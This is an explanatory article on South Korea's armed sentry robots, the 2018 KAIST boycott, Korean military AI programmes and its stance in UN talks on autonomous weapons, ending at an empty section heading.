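# South Korea and autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2025: from the KAIST boycott to the REAIM summit in Seoul

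## South Korea's armed robots and the dispute over human control

Since the mid-2000s, South Korean companies have built armed robots for the country's border with North Korea, the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), which is about 250 kilometres long and has heavy defences on either side. The best-known are fixed gun turrets whose cameras and software can pick out a person and keep the gun trained on them. Governments have argued since 2014 over whether such weapons may also fire without anyone's approval. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers boycotted KAIST, South Korea's leading science university, over a laboratory it had opened with an arms company. South Korean diplomats opposed early treaty negotiations at the United Nations. In September 2024 Seoul hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

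### The SGR-A1

South Korea became a standard example in this debate because of the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun. Samsung Techwin (now Hanwha Aerospace) developed it with Korea University. The government first funded the project in 2003, and prototypes followed in 2006. The commerce ministry presented the robot to the press. The minister, Chung Sye-kyun, said it could replace soldiers in front-line units, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*.

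*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green 2015) gives the fullest description of how the robot works. Three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software spot a target up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. The robot can then give a spoken warning, and its software can recognise gestures of surrender, such as a dropped weapon and raised hands. If the intruder does not surrender, the robot can fire a light machine gun from up to 800 metres away. The ministry gave shorter ranges, 1.2 miles by day and half that at night, but these were for telling a person from a vehicle, which is harder than detecting movement.

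The number of these guns on the border is secret, and published accounts disagree on when they arrived. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) wrote in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, that South Korea was already using armed sentry robots. Velez-Green dates the first reported test in the DMZ to 2010 and cites reports that several units were operational by 2015. But in 2013 the Tribune-Review's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* described deployment as something Samsung still planned. Trials in the DMZ look well established, and permanent deployment is probable, though the evidence for it comes from press reports.

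### Approving a shot, or only stopping it

It is also unclear whether the robot could fire without a person. Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, recalls that Samsung openly advertised the robot's autonomy when it was released in 2006, and describes a "rhetorical U-turn" by South Korea afterwards. By 2007 Samsung insisted to *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a company spokesperson, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

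Lin and colleagues, however, wrote that either a soldier or the robot itself, in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode", can fire the gun, but they cited no source. Later writers still rely on this claim. Velez-Green counts it as confirmation, and Korea Peace Now's *Killer Robots and South Korea*, a campaign factsheet from 2020, links to it. The number of publications repeating the claim may therefore overstate how many people checked it. Velez-Green also cites a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it, but that one word is weak evidence of what the robot could do.

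Engineers and lawyers describe the disagreement by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- With a human in the loop, the machine finds the intruder and then waits. Nothing happens until an operator orders the shot. This is Samsung's account of the SGR-A1.
- With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. Velez-Green thinks reliable reports point to this capability.
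- With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack, or nobody could intervene in time. None of the accounts above alleges that the army runs the SGR-A1 this way.

An operator "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can attack without waiting for approval, so human intervention comes late. Velez-Green, who favours such weapons, concedes that the operator would probably not foresee a wrongful attack and could stop it only after the first victims.

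The two accounts of the SGR-A1 can both be true, because a gun may have an automatic mode that the army keeps switched off. Another Korean turret, DoDAAM's Super aEgis II, suggests how this works in practice. New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2* describes a fully autonomous mode alongside a manual one. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) reports that its engineers added a password lock to calm fears that it would engage on its own. StrategyPage (2020) places the gun on the DMZ, where operators in a control centre usually fire it remotely, and reports that one failed to fire when ordered to during a brief exchange with North Korean troops in May 2020. Whether the turret can act autonomously therefore depends on its settings, which an outsider could not determine by looking at it.

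### The legal vocabulary

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) usually means a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action after activation. States dispute the exact definition, and turrets with an automatic mode show why a rule is hard to write. If capability is the test, such a turret is a LAWS even when a soldier fires every shot, but if the test is actual use, its status changes with its setting. South Korea has owned a less ambiguous example since 1997, when, according to Korea Peace Now, it bought 100 Harpy drones, which patrol a preset area and attack radars there without human intervention. The Harpy has drawn less attention than the sentry guns, perhaps because it targets radars rather than people.

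Many who want limits ask for *meaningful human control*, the standard that people, not machines, must in substance decide on the use of force. The standard has no agreed legal definition, and the requirement that people decide "in substance" is the difficult part. Velez-Green describes operators at a distant base each watching several sentries, and notes that people handle multiple systems badly even outside combat. An operator who approves shots from a row of screens during an attack is formally in the loop but may have no real chance to judge any one target.

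International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and it protects people who surrender. The SGR-A1 does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy because they assumed no civilian could be there. Velez-Green defends this because the zone is so heavily fortified and most North Korean refugees leave through China. A defector could still cross the DMZ on foot, however, and that person's safety would depend on the software that recognises raised hands. None of these accounts gives an error rate for that software.

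Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, states discuss whether IHL needs a supplement. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts on LAWS in May 2014. Since 2017 the formal talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, consists of government delegations. Both the CCW and the GGE decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no participating state objects. One government can therefore stop the group from opening treaty negotiations, or trade its consent for weaker wording. The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states as a treaty would.

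### Why South Korea wants the machines

Seoul lies only 35 miles south of the DMZ, so the defenders have little ground to give up while reinforcements arrive. Robots also don't get tired or bored as human sentries do. Velez-Green uses these points to argue for sentries that fire without waiting for human approval, under a human supervisor. Operators who must approve every shot could lose track of simultaneous attacks, or let a sniper escape in the second it takes to respond. Supervised sentries, in Velez-Green's view, would make an invasion more likely to fail and therefore less likely to happen.

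The case for letting the robot fire without human approval rests on mass assaults and snipers. It is weak for a lone intruder, because the robot's specifications imply that an operator would have time to look. By day, someone spotted at two kilometres has to walk another 1.2 kilometres before coming within range of the gun, which takes about a quarter of an hour. At night, the ministry's figures imply a margin of about two minutes, which is still long enough.

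Opponents of such weapons, including the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, fear instead that states will go to war more readily if they risk machines rather than soldiers. In *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, Choi (2026), a research fellow at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that faster AI-supported decisions leave less time to communicate in a crisis, and that North Korea might use its nuclear weapons early if it came to believe the South could find and destroy them. Velez-Green's argument for deterrence concerns a fixed gun with a range of 800 metres, and does not apply to the AI that Choi discusses, which supports targeting and missile defence for the whole peninsula.

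Manpower has become the more pressing motive. In 2007 IEEE Spectrum suggested that sentry robots might let the government shorten the two years of military service then compulsory for young men. But the army now wants robots because it is running out of young men. Arthur (2024), in *South Korean military paves way for robotic vehicles in its ranks*, reported that the state's first major purchase of ground robots for its troops was meant to make up for the falling number of conscripts.

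South Korean companies also export weapons. DoDAAM sold the Super aEgis II to the United Arab Emirates. Kim (2026), in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, reports that Hanwha Aerospace has sold more than 1,200 of its K9 howitzers to 11 countries and wants to expand to 30. Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) has exported 236 aircraft and hopes to reach about 700 by 2030. Hanwha and KAI are adding autonomy to these product lines, so a treaty restricting it would affect exports as well as border defense.

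### Where the programmes stood in late 2026

The army uses AI mostly for surveillance and to provide information. Choi reports that some border units, including the 22nd Infantry Division, already use AI to review surveillance footage, and that the state has finished upgrading the army's tactical command network to prepare for combining crewed and uncrewed forces. The command system that South Korea shares with the United States has been running since 2015 but does not yet have its planned AI functions. Those functions matter to Seoul because it aims to take over wartime command of its own forces from the United States in 2028.

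The projects below were in development or only planned. "Planned" here means that a company has announced an intention for the 2030s.

| Project | What it would automate | Stage and target date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose ground vehicles | Reconnaissance, transport, lightly armed missions | Tender in April 2024, production to run to December 2026 | Arthur |
| Marine Corps anti-drone vehicle | Detecting, tracking and destroying drones with a 40mm weapon | In development, prototype due in late 2026 | Arthur |
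| K9A2 howitzer | Turret and ammunition handling, with a crew of three or fewer | In development, completion due in 2026 | Kim |
| LIG Nex1 command system | Analysing reconnaissance and issuing commands | In development, 2027 | Choi |
| AI upgrade of the allied command system | Situation analysis and decision support | In development, 2029 | Choi |
| Hanwha loitering weapon | Detecting targets in flight and launching strike drones | In development, 2029 | Choi |
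| KAI's AI pilot for fighter teams | Target detection and proposed responses | Planned, after 2030 | Choi |
| Hyundai Rotem's next tank | Command and fire control | Planned, early to mid-2030s | Kim |
| K9A3 howitzer | Driving and, eventually, operation without a crew | Planned, mid-2030s | Kim |

Hanwha's loitering weapon comes closest to the working definition of a LAWS, though it is unclear from the short description Choi reproduces whether a person approves the strike. The anti-drone vehicle would also engage targets automatically, but those targets are machines. Warships have carried similar guns for decades. Lin and colleagues describe one, the US Navy's Phalanx, which finds, evaluates and fires on incoming missiles by itself.

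On 14 October 2026 the army showed how it hopes to combine such systems. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes an exercise at Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, with 85 advanced systems, some of them prototypes. Troops first detected hostile drones, assessed the threat with an AI decision-support system and brought in a laser weapon and interceptor drones. Smoke-laying drones and uncrewed vehicles then went ahead of the soldiers to search for threats. Finally, uncrewed reconnaissance vehicles and combat engineering vehicles crossed the obstacles before crewed forces. The exercise is part of the Army TIGER+ programme, which is meant to turn a manpower-heavy army into a mixed force of soldiers and machines by 2040. The army already has two test formations, an uncrewed combat unit launched in January 2026 and a mixed squad set up in July. Both are for testing tactics, so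 ordinary units do not necessarily have the equipment.

The exercise also shows how far the programme has moved from the SGR-A1. Velez-Green's defence of autonomous sentries depended on them being stationary, having a short range and facing a strip of land where anyone could be presumed hostile. A vehicle that advances ahead of infantry meets none of those conditions.

### What Korean law says

South Korea's general AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree, according to legal summaries by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, and by the legal publisher Chambers in *A New Era for AI*. The exemption does not cover systems that also have civilian uses, and it applies only to AI that the decree designates. NYCU notes that the European Union's AI Act has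 a similar exemption.

Deleting the defence exemption would have a limited effect, because the Act puts its heavier duties on "high-impact" AI. The list of high-impact areas in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes drinking water and loan assessments but not weapons. The government could add further areas by decree. Two digital-rights groups, APC and Jinbonet (2025), criticised both the exemption and the absence of any category of prohibited AI.

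Choi, writing in March 2026, reports plans to propose a separate law for the military, the Defence AI Framework Act, in the first quarter of the year and enact it in the second. According to Choi, the Act was meant to give defence AI a permanent organisation because scattered responsibilities had slowed adoption. The defence ministry had already created a deputy minister's post and an AI planning bureau in January, and had quadrupled its budget for AI command, target identification and related work to 142.7 billion won. None of the measures Choi describes establishes who must authorise an attack or which functions a weapon may perform alone. IHL still binds the soldiers who use these systems, but neither it nor the AI Basic Act contains a specific rule on autonomy.

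## The 2018 boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, a state-run university in Daejeon, opened a laboratory with Hanwha Systems, a defence company in the Hanwha conglomerate. They named it the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Six weeks later, more than 50 AI researchers in other countries announced that they would stop all work with KAIST. They called off the boycott after five days, once KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, had said publicly that the university would not develop autonomous weapons.

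### The laboratory and the newspaper report

KAIST announced four projects, which New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* quoted from the university's own notice:

- AI-based command and decision systems
- navigation algorithms for very large uncrewed undersea vehicles
- AI-based aircraft training systems
- AI-based tracking and recognition of objects

None of these is a weapon in itself, though some are parts that a weapon could use, as the SGR-A1 uses object tracking.

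The alarm abroad came mostly from a Korea Times article, *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018), which reported that the two partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Jun defined such arms in general as weapons that "search for and eliminate targets without human control", and gave missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters as examples. For the centre itself, Jun listed the same four projects as KAIST did. A Hanwha official said that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that the partners hoped to finish by the end of the year.

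Later accounts merged the general description with the project list. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, reported in Fortune, citing local news, that the project would create software for missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. The boycott's organisers made the same mistake in a press release when they quoted "without human control" as a description of what KAIST was developing. Of Jun's examples, only the submarine matches anything on the centre's list, and that project concerned navigation.

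The phrase "autonomous arms" may have come from the partners themselves. In the Korea Times article *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, Park (2018) traces it to a press release about the centre's opening but does not make clear whether KAIST or Hanwha wrote it. Park adds that the chief executive of Hanwha Systems, Chang Si-kweon, had talked of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". KAIST used milder language in its own notice, writing that the centre would "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence" (quoted in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). KAIST later removed the notice from its website, and Park could not find out why.

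### From private letters to a public threat

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. On 5 March its coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister and sent Shin a copy. Wareham asked whether the centre meant to turn its systems into weapons, and called for a national law against fully autonomous weapons. She also asked the government to explain at the next GGE meeting, in April, how people would keep control over choosing and attacking targets.

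Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, wrote to Shin separately. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hsu in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that, as far as he knew, neither letter got an answer. Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott. Russell also wrote to a former president of KAIST, Steve Kang, who apparently knew nothing about the Hanwha contract because KAIST had signed it after he left office.

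The organisers published the open letter, dated March 2018, on 4 April. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin gave the assurances they had asked for. They would not visit the university, host its researchers or contribute to any research project that involved it.

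The organisers counted 56 signatories from 30 countries, though the published list has 57 names. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed, as did Russell and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Nobody on the list worked at a South Korean institution. Nearly all were academics, and they could withhold contact with leading researchers abroad, which a research university wants.

The boycott covered a whole university, with 60 professors working on AI, because of a complaint about one laboratory. Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found this "a bit extreme", according to Crowder (2018) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Crowder granted that Arkin might have a point, but thought that perhaps only extreme actions could slow these weapons while the UN talks achieved so little. Russell usually has misgivings about boycotts too, but considered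 this one appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement against autonomous weapons. The boycott's breadth probably also made the threat effective. Boycotting only the laboratory would have done KAIST little harm, since few of the signatories were likely to collaborate with a Korean defence centre anyway.

KAIST replied within hours, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. A journalist's enquiry may have helped prompt the reply, because Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that the denial came after the magazine had contacted the university. Shin was "saddened" by the boycott. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott* reports that KAIST also emailed its position to the signatories, and that some thanked the university for clearing the matter up.

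Walsh did not accept the statement at once. He told Times Higher Education that it left "some questions unanswered" (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, 2018), and went back to the co-signatories. On 9 April, the day the GGE meeting opened in Geneva, the organisers announced that the boycott was over.

### The objections to Hanwha

The signatories also distrusted KAIST's partner, Hanwha. In the background notes to their letter, Walsh and colleagues pointed out that Hanwha was involved in making cluster munitions, which scatter many bomblets over a wide area. They wrote that Norway had excluded Hanwha from its $380 billion pension fund for this reason. More than 100 states have signed a convention against cluster munitions, but South Korea has not. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the release that ended the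 boycott. The release dates Norway's exclusion of Hanwha to 2008 and names Hanwha Systems as the builder of both the cluster munitions and the SGR-A1, "a fully autonomous weapon".

The organisers appear to have wrongly attributed both the munitions and the sentry gun to Hanwha Systems. A spokesman for the company told Park that the group's holding company, Hanwha Corporation, makes the munitions. The sentry gun came from what is now Hanwha Aerospace, and whether the gun is fully autonomous is disputed. After the boycott began, KAIST misleadingly played down Hanwha Systems' weapons work by calling it a mere "IT firm". Park notes that the company's own website lists guided weapons and electronic warfare among its products.

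Someone who objects to working with any part of a conglomerate that makes cluster munitions will hardly care which subsidiary produces them. The distinction matters more for predicting what the laboratory would build, but the organisers' evidence on that was weaker than they made it sound. They did not require KAIST to end the partnership, and the Hanwha contract was still in place when the boycott ended.

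### What KAIST promised

Walsh told reporters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions". The demand, KAIST's reply and Walsh's later summary are worded differently, and the differences affect what KAIST is bound to do.

| Text | Who is covered | What it rules out or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the open letter | The centre | It must not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" |
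| Shin's statements | The centre and the whole of KAIST | No "intention" to develop lethal autonomous weapons; no research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control |
| Walsh's summary of 9 April | KAIST | It has agreed not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and to ensure meaningful human control of "any AI-based weapon that will be developed" |

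Shin gave the signatories what they had asked for and went further by extending the promise to the whole university. His statement about KAIST's intentions is weaker than his firm commitment that it "will not conduct" research into autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, because intentions can change.

Shin had ruled out one kind of research, but Walsh's summary, which New Atlas printed, describes a broader commitment. Walsh credited KAIST with a duty to ensure that people control every AI-based weapon it helps to develop, and with following "international norms" in doing so, although states had agreed on no such norm. Sohn, in *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*, went further, reporting an assurance that "AI-based weapons would not be developed", which Shin's statement does not contain.

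Shin's statement is compatible with most military AI. Shin described the centre's aims as logistics, uncrewed navigation and aviation training. That list omits command systems and object tracking, the two announced projects closest to choosing targets, though the university named both elsewhere in its response. Walsh did not object to military AI as such, and called clearing minefields "a perfect job for a robot". Under Shin's statement, KAIST may also work on weapons that a person controls. For example, it could write the software that finds and tracks a target for a gun if a soldier still decides whether to fire.

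Shin stated that the centre's research activities "do not target individual attacks", but it is hard to tell what this excludes. The wording may echo the letter in which Wareham had asked about human control "over individual attacks".

None of the three texts defines "meaningful" or names anyone to decide what it means. Walsh asked at the time how people could control an uncrewed submarine that is underwater and unable to communicate. If such a vessel carried weapons, its operators would have to approve an attack before it dived or let the machine decide whether to attack. Some people would accept approval in advance as meaningful control and others would not. KAIST, however, was working on the submarine's navigation. Read narrowly, its promise would allow it to finish that work even if the navy later armed the vessel.

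The promise also binds only KAIST. Shin described the university's role as educating researchers and providing consultation, which leaves Hanwha free to use the results in its own products.

There was also no agreement on how to check KAIST's work. KAIST did not offer inspections, regular reports or an outside reviewer, and the signatories had not asked for them. Russell told Hsu that this was the best they could hope for "short of repudiating the contract itself", and that many signatories expected to have to "keep an eye" on KAIST's work. Outsiders can follow a university's announced partnerships much more easily than its research, particularly its defence research, and the only penalty available to them was another boycott.

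### Whether the boycott changed anything

Walsh called the action "an overnight success", because KAIST gave its assurances the day after the boycott became public, following more than a month of unsuccessful private requests. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted KAIST to respond. According to KAIST, it had nothing to give up. Shin "reaffirmed" that the university had no intention of building such weapons, but he had apparently not replied when Walsh and the Campaign asked about this in March.

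The evidence about the projects favours KAIST. None of the four projects on the February list is a weapon that selects and attacks targets, and the university named the same four in its response to the boycott. According to Park, KAIST also said that week that it would continue its work with Hanwha and its defence research. The title of Hsu's article refers to the boycott threat terminating a "killer robot" project, but the article reports only Shin's statement, not the cancellation of any project.

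The centre might have moved into autonomous weapons if nobody had complained. Whoever wrote the February press release thought that a race for "autonomous arms" was good publicity, and object tracking for an arms company could have led to weapons later. The boycott demonstrably produced a public commitment that critics can hold KAIST to. It may also have made some contracts more awkward for the university to accept, but that is a guess. Bengio told Hsu that boycotts are worth trying even if they do not always work, because they educate people and governments about the moral side of AI.

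### KAIST's ethics committee and defence research

KAIST did follow up by creating a subcommittee within its AI institute to study ethical questions, as Jun (2018) reported in June 2018 in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*. The institute also planned a workshop for 21 June with one of the university's research groups, and invited Walsh to speak about the arguments for and against autonomous weapons. Jun does not mention any power to review defence contracts or stop a project, so the subcommittee would not have settled who checks the promise.

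KAIST's defence work meanwhile grew. The university had signed an agreement with the army on combat development systems in March 2018, shortly before the boycott. In 2019 it won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, according to its school of electrical engineering. Two professors at the school also obtained a defence laboratory for groups of uncrewed machines. KAIST's *Opening Ceremony of Theatre Defense Research Center* (2020) records another centre, for guidance and control technology, supported by the state's weapons research and procurement agencies. In May 2023 the army moved its Research Center for Future & Innovation from its headquarters to the KAIST campus. According to KED Global (2023), it was the first South Korean military organisation to set up inside a civilian research institution.

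The partnership with Hanwha also continued. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed an agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI. According to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*, the company would support research for three years, and the two would jointly test Hanwha's AI platform. In 2021 Hanwha promised 10 billion won for a space research centre, according to KAIST's *Signed with Hanwha Space Hub for Space Research Center* (2021). In July 2023 Hanwha Aerospace opened an "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST, the project closest to the original controversy. Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* reports that the hub works on military uncrewed vehicles that can find their way across rough ground without prior information.

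None of this clearly breaks Shin's promise. A vehicle that plans its own route does not necessarily decide whom to attack. Research on guidance and on groups of uncrewed machines comes closer to breaking the promise, because guidance steers weapons and a group is hard for one operator to supervise, but a person could still choose the targets in both cases. Whether KAIST has kept its word depends on who authorises an attack in the finished systems, which cannot be learned from the names and aims of research centres.

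### The defence AI centres of 2026

On 12 October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five regional centres meant to bring civilian AI into the armed forces. The first centre is at the Pangyo technology park south of Seoul and works with Ajou University. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the individual services run the centres with civilian institutions, according to *국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소* (오, 2026), a report for the news agency Newspim. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) describes what each centre is supposed to work on, and *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정…전국 5대 국방 AX 거점 구축* (양, 2026) lists which part of the military each belongs to.

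| Centre | Military body | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Pangyo | Army | Humanoid and legged robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance |
| Daejeon | Army | Agentic AI, with support from KAIST |
| Yongsan, Seoul | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Command and control, using classified data |
| Yangjae, Seoul | Air force | Automated target recognition |
| Busan | Navy and marines | Maritime logistics |

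The air force centre opened on 28 October and is to identify five AI projects a year until 2030, according to Edaily's *서울시·공군, AI 국방 협력 거점 가동…2030년까지 AX 과제 연 5개 발굴* (2026).

KAIST therefore seems to have a part in the centre in its home city, one of the five, which was still being planned when the Pangyo centre opened. Its role beyond that is uncertain. Jhoo mentions it in half a sentence and does not describe what the support consists of. The Korea Times says it used generative AI to help publish the article. Hannam University, not KAIST, leads the programme's shared infrastructure and will receive 26.8 billion won up to 2030 to equip all five centres with servers and a common platform for building AI models. 양 names two technical institutes and two companies among Hannam's partners, but not KAIST.

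Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The army could use them for paperwork or for planning attacks, and Jhoo does not specify which use the army has in mind. If KAIST helped build an agent that proposed targets for a commander to approve, it could argue that it was keeping Shin's promise, since a person would still give the order. But the commander might have as little chance to judge each target as an operator watching several sentry guns.

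## South Korea in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

In 2015 South Korea told the other members of the CCW that it was "wary" of weapons that remove meaningful human control. By 2024 it was arguing that the law of war does not always require human involvement. It supported a ban on weapons that no army could use lawfully, but it opposed an early start to treaty negotiations and wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where every member has a veto.

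### The April 2018 session

The Group of Governmental Experts met from 9 to 13 April 2018, starting on the day the researchers called off their boycott of KAIST. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) lists South Korea among the 84 countries that took part and counts 26 states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Austria and others proposed that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree that November to negotiate a treaty. South Korea called negotiations "premature". According to Digital Watch's *Republic of Korea*, it also urged other governments not to ignore defensive autonomous weapons, and wanted international humanitarian law to govern lethal autonomous weapons like any other weapon.

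Wareham reports that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States went further and explicitly rejected any move towards new law. Calling a treaty "premature" allows for one later, but sets no date or condition. Australia had used the word a month earlier, and Russia and the United States were still using it in August 2019, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020).

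The case for defensive weapons covers very different machines. Several governments have argued that some air and missile defences should not count as LAWS, because they follow fixed rules and armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. That is a fair point about guns that shoot down missiles, but border sentry guns, which are also defensive, shoot at people.

South Korea has also said that it neither has LAWS nor intends to acquire them. Whether this is true depends on how LAWS are defined. Its radar-hunting Harpy drones would count as LAWS under the working definition it gave in 2024, which is close to the usual one. Unless South Korea has since retired them, it must have had a narrower definition in mind, perhaps one limited to weapons aimed at people.

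### The 2022 principles

After CCW members failed to agree on treaty negotiations at their review conference in December 2021, South Korea and five allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) offered an alternative. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) proposed that states should not use a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also proposed that states should not design weapons to attack civilians, or weapons that would invariably do them excessive harm.

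The rest of the paper is mostly advice. Governments can carry out legal reviews, test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators and report incidents. Developers can limit a weapon's targets, operating area and running time, or build in a deactivation mechanism. They can also try to reduce automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under the final paragraph, states "intend to" apply these measures "as appropriate" in their national systems and to share their experience voluntarily, so each government would decide how much to do.

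The six states argued that only their proposal could win consensus in the CCW. At least nine others, including Austria, Mexico and Switzerland, doubted that it was enough, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022), an account of informal talks in June 2022. Critics pointed out that the proposal did not ban weapons that people cannot sufficiently control. They also objected to the word "design", since hardly anyone designs a weapon specifically to break the law and the breach usually comes when somebody uses it. In their August text, the six kept the word but also told developers to make a weapon's effects predictable and controllable, to the extent that IHL demands.

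South Korea used stronger language about the role of humans that October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It joined the 70-state *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which stressed the "necessity" for human beings to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" and referred to internationally agreed rules and limits. Austria, which wanted a treaty, and the United States both signed. They could agree because the statement did not define "appropriate" and acknowledged that states understand terms such as "control" differently.

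### The 2023 draft articles

In March 2023 the same six governments rewrote their principles in the form of a treaty, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition covers any weapon that can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator" after activation. A weapon can therefore still meet the definition if a person switches it on and even watches it. Russia proposed a much narrower definition in 2024, which covered only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons that work without any operator involvement and excluded ammunition.

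Article 1 contains the prohibitions. Nobody may design an autonomous weapon to do any of the following:

- target civilians or spread terror among them
- carry out attacks in which civilian harm would invariably be excessive for the military gain
- carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible

Developers must also make it possible to anticipate and control the weapon's effects as far as IHL requires in the circumstances of its use. The draft recommends doing this through testing, legal review and technical limits like those in the 2022 paper.

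Articles 2 to 5 of the draft deal with use. A soldier who relies on the machine must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on the machine's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Commanders must intend to hit military targets, and must not authorise an attack if they expect it to do excessive harm to civilians. They must also work out which precautions are feasible, which may include moving the weapon, changing its hours of operation, giving warnings, monitoring it or choosing different ammunition. These precautions are optional, so the draft does not always require a human supervisor.

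Article 6 adds accountability measures: a responsible chain of human command, investigations of possible violations, and controls that operators can understand. Article 7 provides that the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Much of the text uses the word "must", but breaking an article would be illegal only where existing law already imposes a duty. Even if every CCW member had adopted the draft, South Korea's legal duties would not have changed.

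### An automated gun on the border

Suppose the army installs a turret facing the DMZ and switches on an automatic mode, in which the gun fires at any person it detects in a closed strip of land. The gun cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The draft articles would not forbid the gun itself, because its makers did not design it to target civilians and a commander might lawfully use it in at least one setting, a strip where only enemy soldiers are expected.

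Article 3 fits this case closely. It allows commanders to operate a weapon within a specific location that is itself a military objective, to keep the enemy out. The weapon must be reliable enough for its force to "remain within such locations". A gun guarding an area could therefore pass this reliability test even if it shot everyone there, provided its bullets stayed inside the area. The general duties to spare civilians and take precautions would still apply.

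The draft articles do not mention surrender. International humanitarian law protects a North Korean soldier who walks south with raised hands, and Article 7 preserves that protection, but the draft does not specify how well the gun must recognise the gesture.

Article 2 might be stricter. Urgency might excuse leaving the decision to fire to the machine in a mass assault, but not when the target is a lone walker, because an operator has time to look. A strict reader could therefore conclude that the draft allows automatic fire against an invasion but not against one person on foot. However, under the draft, lawfulness only "may" depend on urgency, so a lenient reader could argue that a lack of urgency does not by itself make automatic fire unlawful.

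Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning the whole class of weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross have also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The table shows how the draft articles and a ban on the whole class would differ when applied to the same turret.

| How the army uses the gun | Six-state draft articles | Ban on weapons without meaningful human control |
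|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each shot | Allowed, subject to ordinary IHL | Allowed if the operator has a real chance to judge the target |
| Automatic fire in a closed strip with no civilians expected | Probably allowed, with feasible precautions | Forbidden |
| The same, after reports that refugees are crossing | The commander must reassess, and stop if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Forbidden |
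| Automatic fire across a road that civilians use | Forbidden, because the gun cannot distinguish them | Forbidden |
| Automatic fire at incoming drones only | Allowed, with feasible precautions | Depends on the treaty's wording; a ban limited to targeting people would allow it |

### Rules for use or a ban on the class

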